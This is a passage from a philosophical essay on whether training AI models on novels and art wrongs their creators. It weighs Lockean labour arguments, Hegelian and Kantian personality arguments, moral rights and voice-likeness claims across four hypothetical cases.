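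This describes the threat well, but it doesn't separate all training from all human learning. Most readers take what they want from the novelist's books all their lives and add nothing to literature, yet she has no complaint against them. A playwright who uses a model to try out ideas, on the other hand, may produce a play that others learn from. If there is a duty to give something back, it seems to be owed to the community of creators. A developer could meet it by funding the arts, the remedy Shoemaker prefers, without asking any particular creator for consent.

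### Do people judge the two alike?

Philosophers may be missing a difference that ordinary people see. Several experiments have tested whether people judge a work more harshly when they believe AI made it. The University of Miami's *AI artwork faces higher legal scrutiny, study finds* (2025) describes one that showed participants a copyrighted work and two identical works that allegedly infringed it, one attributed to a person and the other to AI. Participants judged the AI version less ethical and less fair, and also thought it was worse. Another experiment, described in the University of Georgia's *AI art may lead to more lawsuits*, used advertisements that copied only an artist's style, which copyright allows. Participants set damages of $5,931 against a brand that had used a human designer and more against one that had used AI. Most of those who were told about the AI were ready to find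 infringement.

In *The AI Penalty*, Lee and Moshirnia ran a simulated lawsuit over visual works and found that people rated the same picture lower for artistic merit when they thought AI had made it. This suggests simple prejudice. If so, people's harsher ethical judgments may be no more reliable than their judgments of quality.

Ionela Bara's experiments, by contrast, suggest that at least some disapproval of AI art comes from learning how the systems are trained. In Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, she reports showing people landscapes and portraits that DALL-E 3 had made in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half of them also read a short explanation of how developers train such a system on a large set of pictures and descriptions. Those who read it found making the pictures less acceptable, especially for money or acclaim,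 but liked the pictures just as much. Telling people that the works had been sold or exhibited did not make them more accepting. A test of quick, automatic associations found no strong preference for human art or against AI art. Each of the three experiments had only 100 participants.

None of this settles whether people think training and human learning are morally alike. A direct test would describe a person and a model learning from the same pictures and then ask whether either had wronged the painter. Bara told people about the model's training but not about an art student's, and the legal experiments concerned finished works. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) comes a little closer. Its participants gave credit for AI images both to the users who wrote the prompts and to the artists whose work was used in training. People don't usually credit an artist's pictures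 to every painter she has studied, so they may well see a difference, but the participants didn't judge that case.

Artists disagree about whether AI learns as people do. *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024) reports interviews with 20 novice visual artists, all of whom believed that AI developers train on art without authorisation. Four said that AI learns to paint much as people do, by looking for patterns. Eight said that AI copies differently, because it imitates without adding anything of its own. That second answer concerns the model's output, and would equally condemn a human artist who only imitates.

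### How far the young writer protects the developer

In Case A the developer has the stronger argument so far. The clearest differences between training and human learning don't explain what the developer owed the novelist, and the effects of scale fall on novelists generally. She needs a separate reason to think she is entitled to withhold her work from a machine, whether based on the labour she put into it or on its connection with her as a person. The same is true in Case C, unless posting the stories for readers limited what else anyone could do with them.

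The piracy in Case B changes little here. If the young writer had shoplifted the ten novels, he would owe for the books, but hardly anyone would say that he had stolen his own prose or that he needed the novelist's permission to keep writing.

The closest human parallel to Case D is a ghostwriter whom a publisher hires to study only the ten novels and write more like them. The novelist may despise him, but if imitating a style is allowed, he doesn't wrong her by learning hers. Shoemaker points out that imitation becomes impersonation only when someone leads the audience to believe that the work is the artist's own. The publisher would wrong her if it put her name on the ghostwriter's books, and so would a developer that passed off its model's novels as hers. That complaint survives the human-learning test, even though it also applies to a person, because the wrong is the deception.

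## The labour argument: do creators own what others learn from their work?

The novelist's most obvious reason for thinking she can refuse to let AI train on her books is that she wrote them. They took her perhaps twenty years, and the developer did none of the work. John Locke made the classic version of this argument in *Of Property*, the fifth chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). He was writing about land, acorns and venison, so his argument helps the novelist only if it also holds for books and, as a further claim, for what a machine learns from them.

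### From acorns to novels

Locke supposes that God gave the earth to everybody in common. His puzzle is how one person could come to own any part of it without everyone else's agreement. He answers in steps:

1. People own themselves, and so they own their labour.
2. Someone who takes a thing out of its natural state has mixed labour with it, and so has joined to it something that was already theirs.
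3. Nobody else has a right to that labour, so nobody else has a right to the thing it has become part of.
4. This holds at least where the taker leaves "enough, and as good" in common for others.

Locke says that a man who gathers acorns under an oak owns them as soon as he picks them up, and that he would have starved if he had first needed everyone's consent. Nobody can object because he must leave enough for others, a condition later writers call the proviso. Locke compares him to a man who takes a long drink from a river. Everyone else can still drink their fill, so he "does as good as take nothing at all". Locke also says that whatever people take beyond what they can use before it spoils belongs to others.

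A writer's commons contains words, plots, genres, facts and every book too old for copyright. A novelist works on this material to make a novel. In one way the labour argument looks stronger for novels than for land, because a farmer who encloses a field stops others from ploughing it, while a novelist leaves every word available to other writers. Denis Diderot, whom Goetze quotes in *AI Art is Theft*, thought that if authors didn't own their works, nobody owned anything.

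In *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property Revisited*, the philosopher Adam Moore (2012) drops Locke's metaphor of mixing labour but keeps the rest of his argument. He argues that creating a work gives its creator a weak claim that others should not interfere with it, based on the creator's voluntary effort, desert, and respect for people's freedom to run their own lives. He then applies Locke's proviso as a principle of "no harm, no foul". If the creator's control of the work leaves nobody worse off than they were immediately before, the weak claim becomes a property right.

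Moore illustrates this with a recipe for spicy noodles. Fred writes it down, and Ginger snatches the note. If Fred has forgotten the ingredients, he has lost something. Moore thinks Ginger wrongs Fred even if he remembers the recipe perfectly, because he has lost control of it and of the value he created.

Moore's *Intellectual Property* (2026) defends five separate arguments for such rights. Two are Lockean, and one of those is new and appeals to self-defence and investment as well as labour. Moore also worries that AI models copy the "look and feel" of a person's writing, as Schwartz reports in *Professor advocates for intellectual property rights in world of AI* (2026). Moore accepts that this breaks no copyright law, since the models copy no particular text, but he wants stronger protection for creators. A right to look and feel would protect much more than the sentences the novelist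 wrote.

### Tomato juice, a heavy car and a preacher

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked why people who mix something they own with something they don't should gain the second thing rather than lose the first. If he pours a can of his tomato juice into the sea and its molecules spread evenly through the water, he seems to have wasted the juice rather than come to own the sea.

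Nozick asked why mixing your labour with something you don't own should make it yours, when pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea doesn't make the sea yours. The question is awkward for a farmer, who ploughs soil she didn't make. It is less awkward for a novelist, because although the words already existed, she put a hundred thousand of them in order. So labour gives her a decent case for owning her text. Nozick's question returns if she claims something larger, such as a genre or a share in a model that a developer trained on millions of books, because even ten novels would be a tiny contribution to either.

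Edwin Hettinger's *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989) questions whether a creator's labour accounts for the full value of her work. A novelist writes her own text, but much of its value comes from the language, from earlier writers and from readers who have learned to enjoy novels of that kind. Hettinger compares a creator to the last person needed to lift a car, who shouldn't get all the credit for lifting it. He says the share of market value a labourer should receive is "a question of social policy", and insisting on a moral right to the fruits of labour doesn't answer it.

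In *Saving Locke from Marx*, Mossoff (2012) replies that Hettinger has replaced Locke's theory with a different one, in which physical labour creates economic value in proportion to the effort. This seems right as a defence of ownership. Locke's gatherer owns his acorns whatever their market price, and a novelist can own her text no matter who taught her to write. But creators who ask for a share of AI companies' revenue are making a claim about value, so Hettinger's objection still works against them.

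The Acton Institute (2007), a think tank, replies that earlier contributors could in principle all get their due in a free market, where their due is whatever willing buyers agree to pay them. This doesn't work for Jane Austen, who is dead, or for the English language, which nobody can sell. It does work for a living novelist, since a developer could have made her an offer. But if free exchange determines what she is due, a developer who never approached her can't claim she has already received it.

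Seana Shiffrin's 2001 essay on Lockean arguments for intellectual property starts from Locke's premise that the earth belongs to everyone. Locke lets individuals take things out of the commons because many things are useless until one person has them to himself. Fruit, he writes, must be a man's own before it can do him any good. Unlike an acorn, a story can be used by everyone at once, so this reason does not apply to it and the presumption in favour of common use remains. Law & Liberty's *Why "If Value, Then Rights" Is Untenable* similarly denies that Locke's argument supports rights in works of the mind in the way it supports rights in physical things.

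Moore answers arguments of this sort with his example of the perfect memory. He holds that Ginger wrongs Fred even though Fred can go on cooking, much as a trespasser who does no damage still trespasses. But this assumes that the recipe is Fred's, which is what Shiffrin doubts. A better reply would be that a writer can't make a living from stories that everyone may reprint. This is a good reason to give her control over sales, but it is an argument from consequences, so it justifies only as much control as writers need to keep writing.

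In *A Property Right in Self-Expression* (1993), Wendy Gordon uses the proviso to protect people who come after the creator. She imagines a preacher who tells his flock to avoid doctors, citing writings he calls divinely inspired. Some of the congregation interpret the writings differently. If the preacher's ownership prevents them from quoting and printing the passages that support their reading, they are worse off than if the text had never existed, so the proviso limits what he owns.

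Moore says he objects only if Gordon means frustrated wishes, not damage to people's real well-being. Their deeper disagreement is over what to compare. Moore compares people's situation under the creator's control with their situation just before the work existed. Ginger had no recipe before Fred invented it, so she loses nothing if he keeps it to himself. Lambrecht (2015), in *On water drinkers and magical springs*, challenges the argument, which he finds in Moore, Nozick and the legal scholar Justin Hughes, that copyright always passes this test.

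On Moore's measure, the novelist could forbid the young writer to learn anything from her books, because he would be no worse off than if she had never written them. He would then need her permission to learn, and the labour argument would fail the human-learning test. Gordon's approach gives him a stronger claim to learn from her books. He grew up among readers whose tastes her novels had already changed, so if he may not learn from those novels, he is at a disadvantage he would not have had in a world without them. A defender of Locke who wants people to be able to learn without permission therefore has good reason to side with Gordon.

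### Stolen grain

Goetze's case against image generators starts from a comparison that a digital artist made on Twitter. Bakers buy wheat from farmers. AI companies, the artist wrote, have built robots that harvest the wheat without the farmers' consent and deliver it to the bakers. The bakers still make bread, but the farmers get nothing.

Goetze argues that artists own their works because they own their labour and apply it to building blocks that nobody owns, such as language, stories and artistic processes. A developer who scrapes those works to train a model resembles a thief who bakes a cake with a farmer's grain. The baking is real work, but the thief has no right to the cake because he had no right to the grain. Courts have sometimes reasoned this way. In 1850 New York's highest court held that whisky made from another man's corn belonged to the owner of the corn if the distiller had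 known that it wasn't his.

Goetze recognises an obvious problem with the comparison, which is that the artist still has her picture while the farmer no longer has her grain. Goetze answers that the different kinds of art theft all involve using, without consent, something over which the victim has a claim, and that the wrong lies in the disrespect. This deals with the problem but leaves open which uses the victim's claim covers.

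Ownership doesn't normally cover every benefit that other people get from a thing. Nobody may take a farmer's wheat, but a painter may sell a picture of her field, and a neighbour's bees may feed on her clover. A young farmer may watch over the hedge to see when she sows and how far apart she sets the rows, and grow better wheat as a result. They all gain from her labour without stealing from her. The same goes for Fred's noodles. Ginger took his private note, which contained the entire recipe, but if she had eaten at his restaurant and worked out at home how to make something similar, few people would think she had stolen anything.

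When a developer buys a novel and trains a model on it, and the weights keep none of the text, the training is closer to learning from the novelist's work than to taking it. If the weights keep whole chapters, however, the developer does have part of what the novelist made.

Locke condemns the man who meddles with land that someone else has improved, because he wants "the benefit of another's pains", to which he has no right. A creator might quote this passage to object to others learning from their work, but the man Locke condemns wants the field itself, even though equally good land lies unused nearby. Locke doesn't forbid him to copy his neighbour's way of ploughing.

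Goetze treats training differently from human learning on the grounds that artists share work under customs that let other people learn from it but don't cover mass collection for AI. That may well be true, but the argument rests on what artists agreed to rather than on their labour. A daughter who inherited her father's paintings and put them online could make the same complaint, even though she painted none of them.

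In *The AI-Copyright Trap*, the Canadian law professor Carys Craig (2025) thinks arguments like Goetze's rest on a fallacy, "if value, then right", which assumes that anyone who gets value from a work without permission must have taken something that belongs to its owner. Craig rejects this assumption, quoting another article by Gordon: "A culture could not exist if all free riding were prohibited within it."

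The label is only partly fair to Goetze, who argues from labour to ownership of the work without mentioning what the work is worth. But Goetze needs an argument for the next step, from owning the work to controlling whatever others get out of it, and doesn't give one.

Craig's practical objections are more mixed. One is that a rule for novels would also cover the scientific papers that medical researchers analyse. That is a serious worry about legislation, but Goetze is arguing about ethics and sets the details of the law aside. Another objection weakens the labour argument more. People can sell what they own, and creators often sign their rights over to publishers and record companies. A power to forbid training would then end up with businesses that did none of the creative labour supposed to justify it.

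Craig also uses Nozick's example against the creators, arguing that they can no more control single digital copies inside a technical process than they can get their tomato juice back out of the sea. This overlooks that Nozick poured out his own juice. If someone else takes my can of juice and empties it into his swimming pool, I don't own the pool, but he owes me for the can. Whether the developer owes the novelist anything on this ground depends on whether it paid for its copy of the novel.

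### Leaving enough for others

Goetze's complaint that image generators use up a shared pool of art rests on Locke's proviso, which requires people who take from a common stock to leave "enough, and as good" for others. Goetze grants that the proviso doesn't apply directly, since a picture is still there for everyone else after a model learns from it. But income and opportunities are limited, so Goetze draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a society should distribute such goods equally unless an unequal distribution benefits those who have least. Goetze argues that image generators take opportunities from artists who are already badly off and enrich companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Goetze concludes that the generators violate the proviso by "suffocating the competition".

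Even if AI is crowding artists out badly, which is a question of evidence, it isn't clear that this gives them a complaint as owners. The proviso limits what people may take from a stock that nobody owns, to protect everyone else who has a share in it. If the novelist's ownership of her books covers training, the developer has taken her property and wronged her, even if every writer grew rich as a result. If it doesn't, the developer may use her books as an unowned resource, and she has the same complaint as everyone who fishes the lake alongside the trawler.

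Goetze's own remark about remedies supports this. Goetze says royalties for training would leave the unjust distribution in place. Asking permission would presumably leave it in place too, since a model could put just as many illustrators out of work even if every contributor had agreed to the training.

Moore faced the same difficulty in an ordinary business case. Fred and Ginger write nearly identical programs at the same time, but Fred has a distribution contract that lets him swamp the market. If lost opportunities count as harm, Fred breaks the proviso merely by selling his own product, which Moore thinks is the wrong result. He suggests that Ginger owed her opportunities to the same system of property that let Fred beat her, that a chance of sales is worth less than the sales, and that the system as a whole may make up her loss. A developer could tell the novelist all of this, but she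 would be entitled to ask how the system is making up her own loss.

Taken strictly, Locke's proviso sets a condition on acquiring property, and the developer has acquired a model, whose weights it may keep to itself. If that leaves other people worse off, the developer loses its exclusive right to the model. The natural remedy would be to let everyone use the model, which would bring the novelist no money and probably more competitors.

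The proviso does help the novelist in a smaller way. Chatterjee, in *Intellectual Property, Independent Creation, and the Lockean Commons*, points out that copyright, unlike a patent, never blocks independent creation. A poet who happens to write the same lines as another poet, without having seen them, infringes nothing. Chatterjee thinks this difference matters to Lockean theory. A patent can take from a second inventor something he would have had without the first. A right to keep ten novels out of a corpus would take nothing like that from a developer, which would still have millions of other books and a model much like its current one. So Locke's condition wouldn't stop the novelist from having such a right, but she lacks a reason to think that her labour gave it to her.

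### Whose labour is in the model?

Engineers also labour when they collect and clean the text, design the model and keep the machines running for months. By Locke's argument, they own what they make if they were free to use the materials. They could also borrow his defence of enclosing land. Locke estimated that a cultivated acre yields at least ten times as much as an equally good acre left waste, so a farmer who lives better off ten enclosed acres than off a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. A developer might say the same about turning a million half-forgotten books into a tool that helps anybody write a letter. The legal scholar Justin Hughes objects that new wealth doesn't increase the common stock if it stays the labourer's private property. People outside the company benefit from the model only on the company's terms.

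Hettinger's car analogy applies to developers as well as novelists. A company that trains a model is the last of many people to help lift the car, and its labour no more entitles it to the whole value than a novelist's labour entitles her. Labour also gives no one a clear claim to own what a model writes. Elmahjub (2025) argues in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* that neither labour nor the other usual justifications can support copyright in raw AI output, because a model's statistical inference comes between what a person intends and the words or pictures that result. If Elmahjub is right, a chatbot's pastiche of the novelist belongs to no one, including her.

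The public's share matters most for what a model learns. Much of what a general model picks up from a novel is grammar, idiom, the way people interrupt each other, and how long a mystery can withhold the murderer's name. The novelist found these things in the commons, and labour gives her title only to what she added: the particular sentences, plots and characters and, if Moore is right, the look and feel. A model trained on millions of books is least likely to retain these additions from an ordinary author's work. Fine-tuning on her novels mainly teaches the model what she added, because it already has the grammar.

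### Verdicts on the four cases

In Case A, the developer paid for its copies, and its model mostly learned things the novelist had taken from the common stock, so the labour argument gives her no claim to consent or compensation. A follower of Moore could reply that an author has the right to control whatever anyone learns from her work. But then the young writer would need the novelist's permission too, unless Gordon's proviso protects him, and the follower of Moore would need a further argument to show why it protects him and not the engineers.

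The labour argument is strongest in Case B. The pirated files contain the product of the novelist's work, and she never agreed to let anyone have it on those terms. She has a consent claim over the copies, so she can insist that the developer delete them, and a compensation claim for at least the price of ten books. Goetze's thief, who bakes a cake from stolen grain, would have to give up the cake as well. That is easy to accept when all the grain is stolen, but it is harder to accept that the developer should give up the model, because her novels are a tiny part of the training data and ten copies from a bookshop would have produced exactly the same model. Taking the profits away from pirates might still be good policy, as a deterrent, but her work on ten novels doesn't entitle her to the model.

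The writer in Case C charged nothing for her stories, so the labour argument gives her no claim to compensation. She still owns the text and can set terms for copying it. If she had posted a notice against commercial copying, the argument would support a consent claim against a developer that ignored it. Without a notice, it supports neither claim, and whether training on her stories wronged her depends on what a writer agrees to by putting a story where anyone can read it.

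Case D is where the developer comes closest to taking what is hers. Nearly all of the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original comes from her ten novels, with some help from the engineers, so Hettinger's problem of dividing up the value mostly disappears. If her chapters are in the weights, she has a consent claim against anyone who distributes them. If the weights hold only her style, she is in the same position as with the ghostwriter, who also makes a living from her labour without taking her property. Moore's right to look and feel would give her a claim against both the developer and the ghostwriter. Without that right, the labour argument gives her a claim against neither. The company might still owe her something for a product that would be worthless without her, but it would owe this as a matter of fairness, whether or not she owns anything the model learned.

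## The personality argument: is a work part of its author?

The novelist's anger may have little to do with how hard she worked. Even if she had dashed off all ten novels in one summer, she might feel that the developer had taken something closer to her than a field is to a farmer. People who feel this way often say that a work is part of its author, which can mean several things. Hegel thought that people make themselves real through what they own and make. Kant thought that a book is its author speaking. Many countries have "moral rights" laws, which let authors protect their names and texts even after selling the copyright. Training could wrong an author in one of these senses but not the others.

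### Putting oneself into things

The first idea comes from the German philosopher Hegel, in *Hegel's Philosophy of Right* (1820). He thought a person's freedom stays abstract until she gives it a form outside her head. When she claims a thing, shapes it and uses it, she turns a private intention into something that other people can see and have to respect. Learning and talent are inside her, but she can put them into a book and sell the book like any other thing. She may also hire out her skills for a limited time. But if she sold all her time and everything she produced, she would be giving someone else what Hegel calls "the substance of my being", as a slave does.

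In *Property and Personhood* (1982), the American legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin asked which possessions matter to people in this way. If a wedding ring is stolen from a jeweller, insurance money makes up the loss, but no replacement will do for a woman whose own ring is stolen. Radin calls the jeweller's ring fungible property and the wearer's ring personal property. The French product designer whom Kyi and colleagues interviewed drew much the same distinction, minding the use of personal pieces but not of company work. Radin doesn't think every attachment deserves respect, and gives the example of a shoe fetishist's attachment to his shoe. Her test is whether people broadly agree that the attachment belongs to a healthy life, and a novelist's attachment to her novels clearly does.

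On this view it is hard to say what the novelist loses when AI is trained on her novels. Unlike someone who has lost a ring, she still has her novels unchanged, and she can reread, revise or disown them. Hegel also says that someone who buys a copy owns it completely, though the author may keep the power to make more copies. He thinks the whole purpose of such a work is for other people to take it into their own thinking. He sees no precise way to tell when restating someone's ideas becomes plagiarism, and leaves the matter to writers' sense of honour.

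One of Hegel's remarks favours the novelist. He says that learning is more than memorising, because people can take in another person's thoughts only by thinking them again. Adjusting weights is presumably not thinking in his sense, so his approval of people learning from a work may not extend to models. But someone who buys a novel to press flowers in doesn't think its thoughts again either, and Hegel would say that this is allowed because the buyer owns the copy.

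In *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property*, Justin Hughes (1988) identifies a paradox in the idea that people own what expresses them. If an author is willing to sell a work outright, that suggests it no longer expresses her, so she has no claim to decide who gets it. The paradox doesn't arise when she sells copies but keeps her rights in the work. Hughes thinks the royalties even serve her personality, because each buyer recognises her as the person behind the work. He adds that the public must be able to identify her as its creator, and that nobody may change it without her approval. The developer in Case A has paid for its copies and shows nobody an altered text, so it violates neither condition.

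The personality argument also fits some works in a corpus much better than others. Hughes points out that a map of Tolkien's Middle-earth may be full of its maker's personality, while a road map of Ohio has hardly any because the facts leave the mapmaker so little choice. A claim based on self-expression would therefore be stronger for poems than for instruction manuals. Some authors don't see their work as part of themselves. Jorge Luis Borges, whom Hughes quotes, wrote that the good parts of his pages belonged to no one, not even to him, but "to the Spanish language or to tradition".

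### A book as a speech

Kant's 1785 essay doesn't depend on anyone's feelings about a book. Kant, in *Of The Injustice of Counterfeiting Books*, wanted to explain why a printer may not publish a pirated edition from a copy he has lawfully bought, given that people can usually do what they like with their own things. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A book is a speech that its author makes to the public, and a publisher only delivers it.
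2. So anyone who publishes the book conducts the author's business in the author's name.
3. Nobody may do that without authority, and owning a copy doesn't give it to them.
4. A pirate has no authority, so he must hand over his profits and make good the loss.

Kant imagines a publisher telling the public "I answer for nothing", since the author is the one speaking. Someone who owns a copy may burn it in front of the author but may not read it to the public without consent.

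Kant's essay is less useful to today's creators than its reputation suggests. He thought the damages belonged to the authorised publisher, because the author had already handed over the business of publishing. He allowed people to rework someone else's book and publish the result under their own names, and he allowed unauthorised translations. He also thought anyone could copy a drawing or statue and sell the copies, because he considered a work of art a thing and a book an act. Illustrators have led much of the protest against image generators, and Kant would have given them no protection even against plain copying.

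In *What's Wrong with Copying?* (2015), Abraham Drassinower builds a theory of copyright on the same foundation. He treats a work as an act of communication and infringement as taking over another person's speech. He calls this "compelled speech", according to IP Osgoode, a programme at a Toronto law school that hosted a talk on the book. The theory also explains why copyright never blocks independent creation. If two poets happen to write the same lines, each has spoken for herself. In an earlier article, *A Note on Incentives, Rights, and the Public Domain in Copyright Law* (2011), he argued that a theory based on the dignity of authors also protects the public domain. If the novelist has rights because she is a speaker, her critics and the young writer have the same rights. The theory therefore passes the human-learning test without a special exemption.

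Carys Craig, commenting on the same talk, said that an unauthorised copier never makes the author speak. In her view, he acknowledges the author if he names her and silences her if he doesn't. But someone who publishes the novelist's private letters under her name acknowledges her and still makes her address people she never chose to address. Shoemaker similarly argues that repeating what someone said in confidence can wrong her even if the quotation is accurate and credited to her.

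Shoemaker's main reply to the Kantian complaint is that training has no audience. An actor who rehearses one of the novelist's chapters in an empty theatre hasn't yet read it to anybody. Drassinower's theory supports the same conclusion. Borghi's *Copyright use and the many faces of property* describes how Drassinower treats two American cases, one about a company that copied students' essays to detect plagiarism and the other about Google's scanning of books for its search engine. The courts held that the copying was fair use. Drassinower thinks it wasn't a use of the works at all, because nobody was using them to communicate.

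The novelist could object that a language model, unlike a plagiarism detector, learns to write from her writing. That is a reason to examine closely what the model writes afterwards, but it doesn't make the training itself a speech, and any new text the model writes isn't her speech either. If the model has memorised her text, Kant's argument applies in full. A company whose chatbot reproduces a songwriter's verses for anyone who asks is delivering the songwriter's words to the public without authority.

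### Attribution and integrity

Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors two moral rights. The right of attribution lets them claim authorship of their works, and the right of integrity lets them object to changes that would damage their honour or reputation. Countries enforce these rights very differently. According to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), the United States relies on a patchwork of federal and state laws and industry customs, while French authors can even recall a work if their views change. Moral rights matter most to creators who have sold their other rights in a work. A screenwriter whose studio holds the copyright has no say in whether the studio licenses her scripts for training, but she keeps her moral rights under the treaty.

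Catanzaro argues in a New York University law journal that moral rights should become the focus of copyright law now that machines can produce works at almost no cost. But nobody seems to have applied these rights to training data yet. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) examines official reports and proposed laws and finds none that does. It leaves open whether a developer violates the right of attribution by removing authors' names from a dataset, or the right of integrity by training a model that competes with them.

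Training probably violates neither the right of attribution nor the right of integrity. Attribution concerns how a work appears to its readers, and an uncredited copy on a developer's server misleads nobody. Crediting every author behind a general model's answer would take a list as long as a large library's catalogue. Kyi and colleagues add that it is hard to say how credit would pass from one stage of development to the next, because many people help build a model and database authors in the European Union have moral rights of their own. Turning a novel into tokens changes the file, but it probably doesn't violate the novel's integrity because no reader will judge the novel by the tokens.

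Outputs raise a different problem because they can misrepresent an author. The chatbot in the Munich case gave GEMA's lawyers the right songs with some of the words changed. If a user takes the garbled verses for the original, the songwriter looks like a worse writer than he is, which the right of integrity exists to prevent. A model can also make up a paragraph and credit it to the novelist. This violates her right of attribution because it names her as the author of something she never wrote.

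The French right of recall comes closest to giving authors a say over training. Suppose the novelist comes to hate one of her early stories and withdraws it. A publisher can stop printing it, but OpenAI told the Munich court that it can't currently remove a particular work from a trained model. If the model has memorized the text, her right of recall means little unless the developer can stop the model from reproducing it. If the model has learned only general lessons about how stories work, it is hard to see what is left to recall, since withdrawing a story doesn't oblige its readers to forget what they learned from it.

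### Helping a cause one opposes

A novelist might accept all of this and still have an objection that it doesn't address. Suppose she is a pacifist, and an army uses a general model trained on her books to write its recruitment posters. She complains that the developer has made her contribute to something she thinks is wicked, even though nobody has attributed words to her or changed what she wrote. Her complaint resembles Kant's, since both are about using what a person did for a purpose she hasn't authorised.

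In the familiar examples of this wrong, the worry is that an audience will connect the artist with a cause or message. Georgia Jenkins (2025), in *A Principle of Artistic Data Sovereignty*, mentions politicians who use songs in their campaigns without permission. Hughes thinks that an artist may still object if a fringe political or religious group adopts an image he has abandoned. In *Deckmyn*, a case about a parody, the European Union's highest court recognised that a copyright holder has a legitimate interest in not being associated with a harmful message. But nobody who sees the recruitment poster will think of the novelist. Jenkins concludes that such a claim against training would need output that harms the artist and enough transparency to show whose works the developer used.

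Without an audience, the objection can rest only on the forced contribution itself. Forcing people to contribute can be wrong even when nobody knows about it, as when a state taxes religious dissenters to support a church they reject. But the tax takes money the dissenters could have spent on their own chapel. The novelist had already finished her books when the developer bought them, and she didn't have to do anything or give anything up.

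If her complaint required only that her books had helped an end she opposes, it would forbid far too much. The young writer may take a job writing speeches for a party she loathes, using what he learned about building sentences from her books. A general might learn from her war novel how soldiers lose heart, and use that to keep his own troops fighting. A preacher might study an atheist's book in order to refute it. Anyone who publishes risks helping her opponents. She could limit the complaint to machines, but she would need to explain why a machine's help to the army wrongs her when the young writer's wouldn't. Without an explanation, her right is as ad hoc as the narrow right that Shoemaker rejected in his comparison with patents.

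Her position is stronger if she has refused in advance, as some authors now do in print. Her complaint is then that the developer overrode her refusal, which doesn't depend on whether the book is part of her. Even if she hasn't refused, a developer that learns of a sincere objection can usually leave out one writer's books with almost no burden, and it would be decent to do so, though this is weaker than a duty to ask her first.

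### Imitating one living writer

Shoemaker tests the personality argument on an invented illustrator, David Davidson. Fans ask an image generator for a Valkyrie riding a griffon "in the style of David Davidson". Shoemaker accepts that Davidson has lost control over something he valued, but denies that he was ever entitled to that control. As with the ghostwriter, imitating his style becomes impersonation only when someone deceives the audience.

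This is a good defence of a general image generator, which most people use for purposes that have nothing to do with Davidson. The user chooses to name him and decides whether to pass the picture off as his. It is less convincing for a model built to imitate one living artist, because the developer has chosen the target. Someone who sells rubber stamps of the novelist's signature can't put all the blame on the buyers who sign letters with them. The comparison is not exact, because such a stamp has few honest uses and a model of her style has several. A fan might generate a sequel for himself, and she might use the model to draft her next book. So the comparison supports a duty to guard against deception, for example by labelling the output, more than a duty not to build the model.

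Shoemaker also expects impersonation to become less of a problem as imitations spread, presumably because people will stop assuming that a picture in Davidson's style is by Davidson. That would protect him from false credit. But readers who have learned to doubt every text in the novelist's style may also doubt her real eleventh novel, and she will find it harder to claim her own work.

The author in Case D can make a stronger complaint by drawing on Hegel, who says that people may sell single products of their skill but not the whole of it. The developer collects everything she has published and builds a model that can go on writing as she does. The model reproduces her ability to write the next book, and she never put that ability on sale. Readers will find her irony and her cadences in stories on subjects she would never have touched. Kant's publisher could at least point to an author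 who would answer for the book, but these stories have no such author.

The developer can reply that the novelist, unlike a slave, can still use her abilities as she chooses. She has lost only the advantage of being the one person who could write like her, and the publisher's ghostwriter gains the same ability from the same ten novels. The developer can also follow Kant's rule for reworked books by publishing under its own name and answering for what it publishes. The novelist also can't easily say that the new stories are her speaking. If Elmahjub is right that an AI system breaks the bond between a person and a work, the model's stories don't express anyone's personality, including hers.

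The reply succeeds against her claim to forbid the training, unless she is also willing to forbid the ghostwriter from reading her work. It works less well against her objection to a product that uses her identity to sell.

### Voice and likeness

Singers and actors have a more direct complaint than novelists. In the 1980s an advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a Ford commercial. Her agent declined, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as she could. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that Midler had a claim, because advertisers may not deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. The agency had permission to use the song, so her claim did not depend on copyright.

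Hughes calls a person's public image, which includes her features, mannerisms and history, the ideal property for the personality argument. A person's face is already hers, while a novel is at best an expression of its author. American law treats the right of publicity, which protects celebrities' identities, separately from copyright (Fisher 1998, *Theories of Intellectual Property*). The moral claim is not limited to celebrities. If a fraudster clones a man's voice and phones his mother to ask for money, he wrongs the man even if the man has never performed. And a singer who has sold all her recordings to a record company still has a claim over a model that sings new songs in her voice, because her claim does not depend on the recordings.

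A claim like this need not be a claim of ownership. Borghi discusses a leukaemia patient whose cells University of California researchers developed into a patented cell line. The state's supreme court ruled that he did not own the cells or the products made from them, but allowed him to sue his doctors for breaching the duty that arose from their relationship with him.

Voice claims also pass the human-learning test. Midler's backing singer could have learned from her phrasing and used it in clubs throughout her own career without wronging Midler. The advertisement was wrong because it used the public's recognition of Midler to sell cars after she had refused, and it would have been just as wrong if a machine had sung.

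A prose style is partly like a voice, since devoted readers can sometimes recognise an author from one page. But a voice is produced by one person's body, while a style consists of choices that other people can make too, and whole schools of writers have shared one. So the novelist's claim over her style is weaker than Midler's claim over her voice, though the novelist does have a comparable claim over her name.

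### How the four cases come out

In Case A, the personality argument doesn't give the novelist a claim to either consent or compensation. The developer doesn't deliver her speech to anyone or alter a text that readers will see, and nothing it sells depends on who she is. If the model later reproduces her chapters or attributes its own paragraphs to her, she will have a complaint about that output.

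Case B involves the wrong Kant was writing about, because the people who run the pirate library are delivering her speech to the public without her authority. By downloading the books, the developer acts more like the reader of a pirated edition than like its publisher. That changes if the developer's software also passes the files on to others, as file-sharing programs commonly do. The training that follows adds no further wrong of this kind.

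In Case C, she published the stories on her own website for anyone to read. The case would be very different if they had been private drafts, because she would not have chosen an audience for them. A company that only trains on the stories isn't speaking in her name, as it would be if it reprinted them. If she takes a story down because she no longer stands by it, the developer has good reason to delete its copy before training another model.

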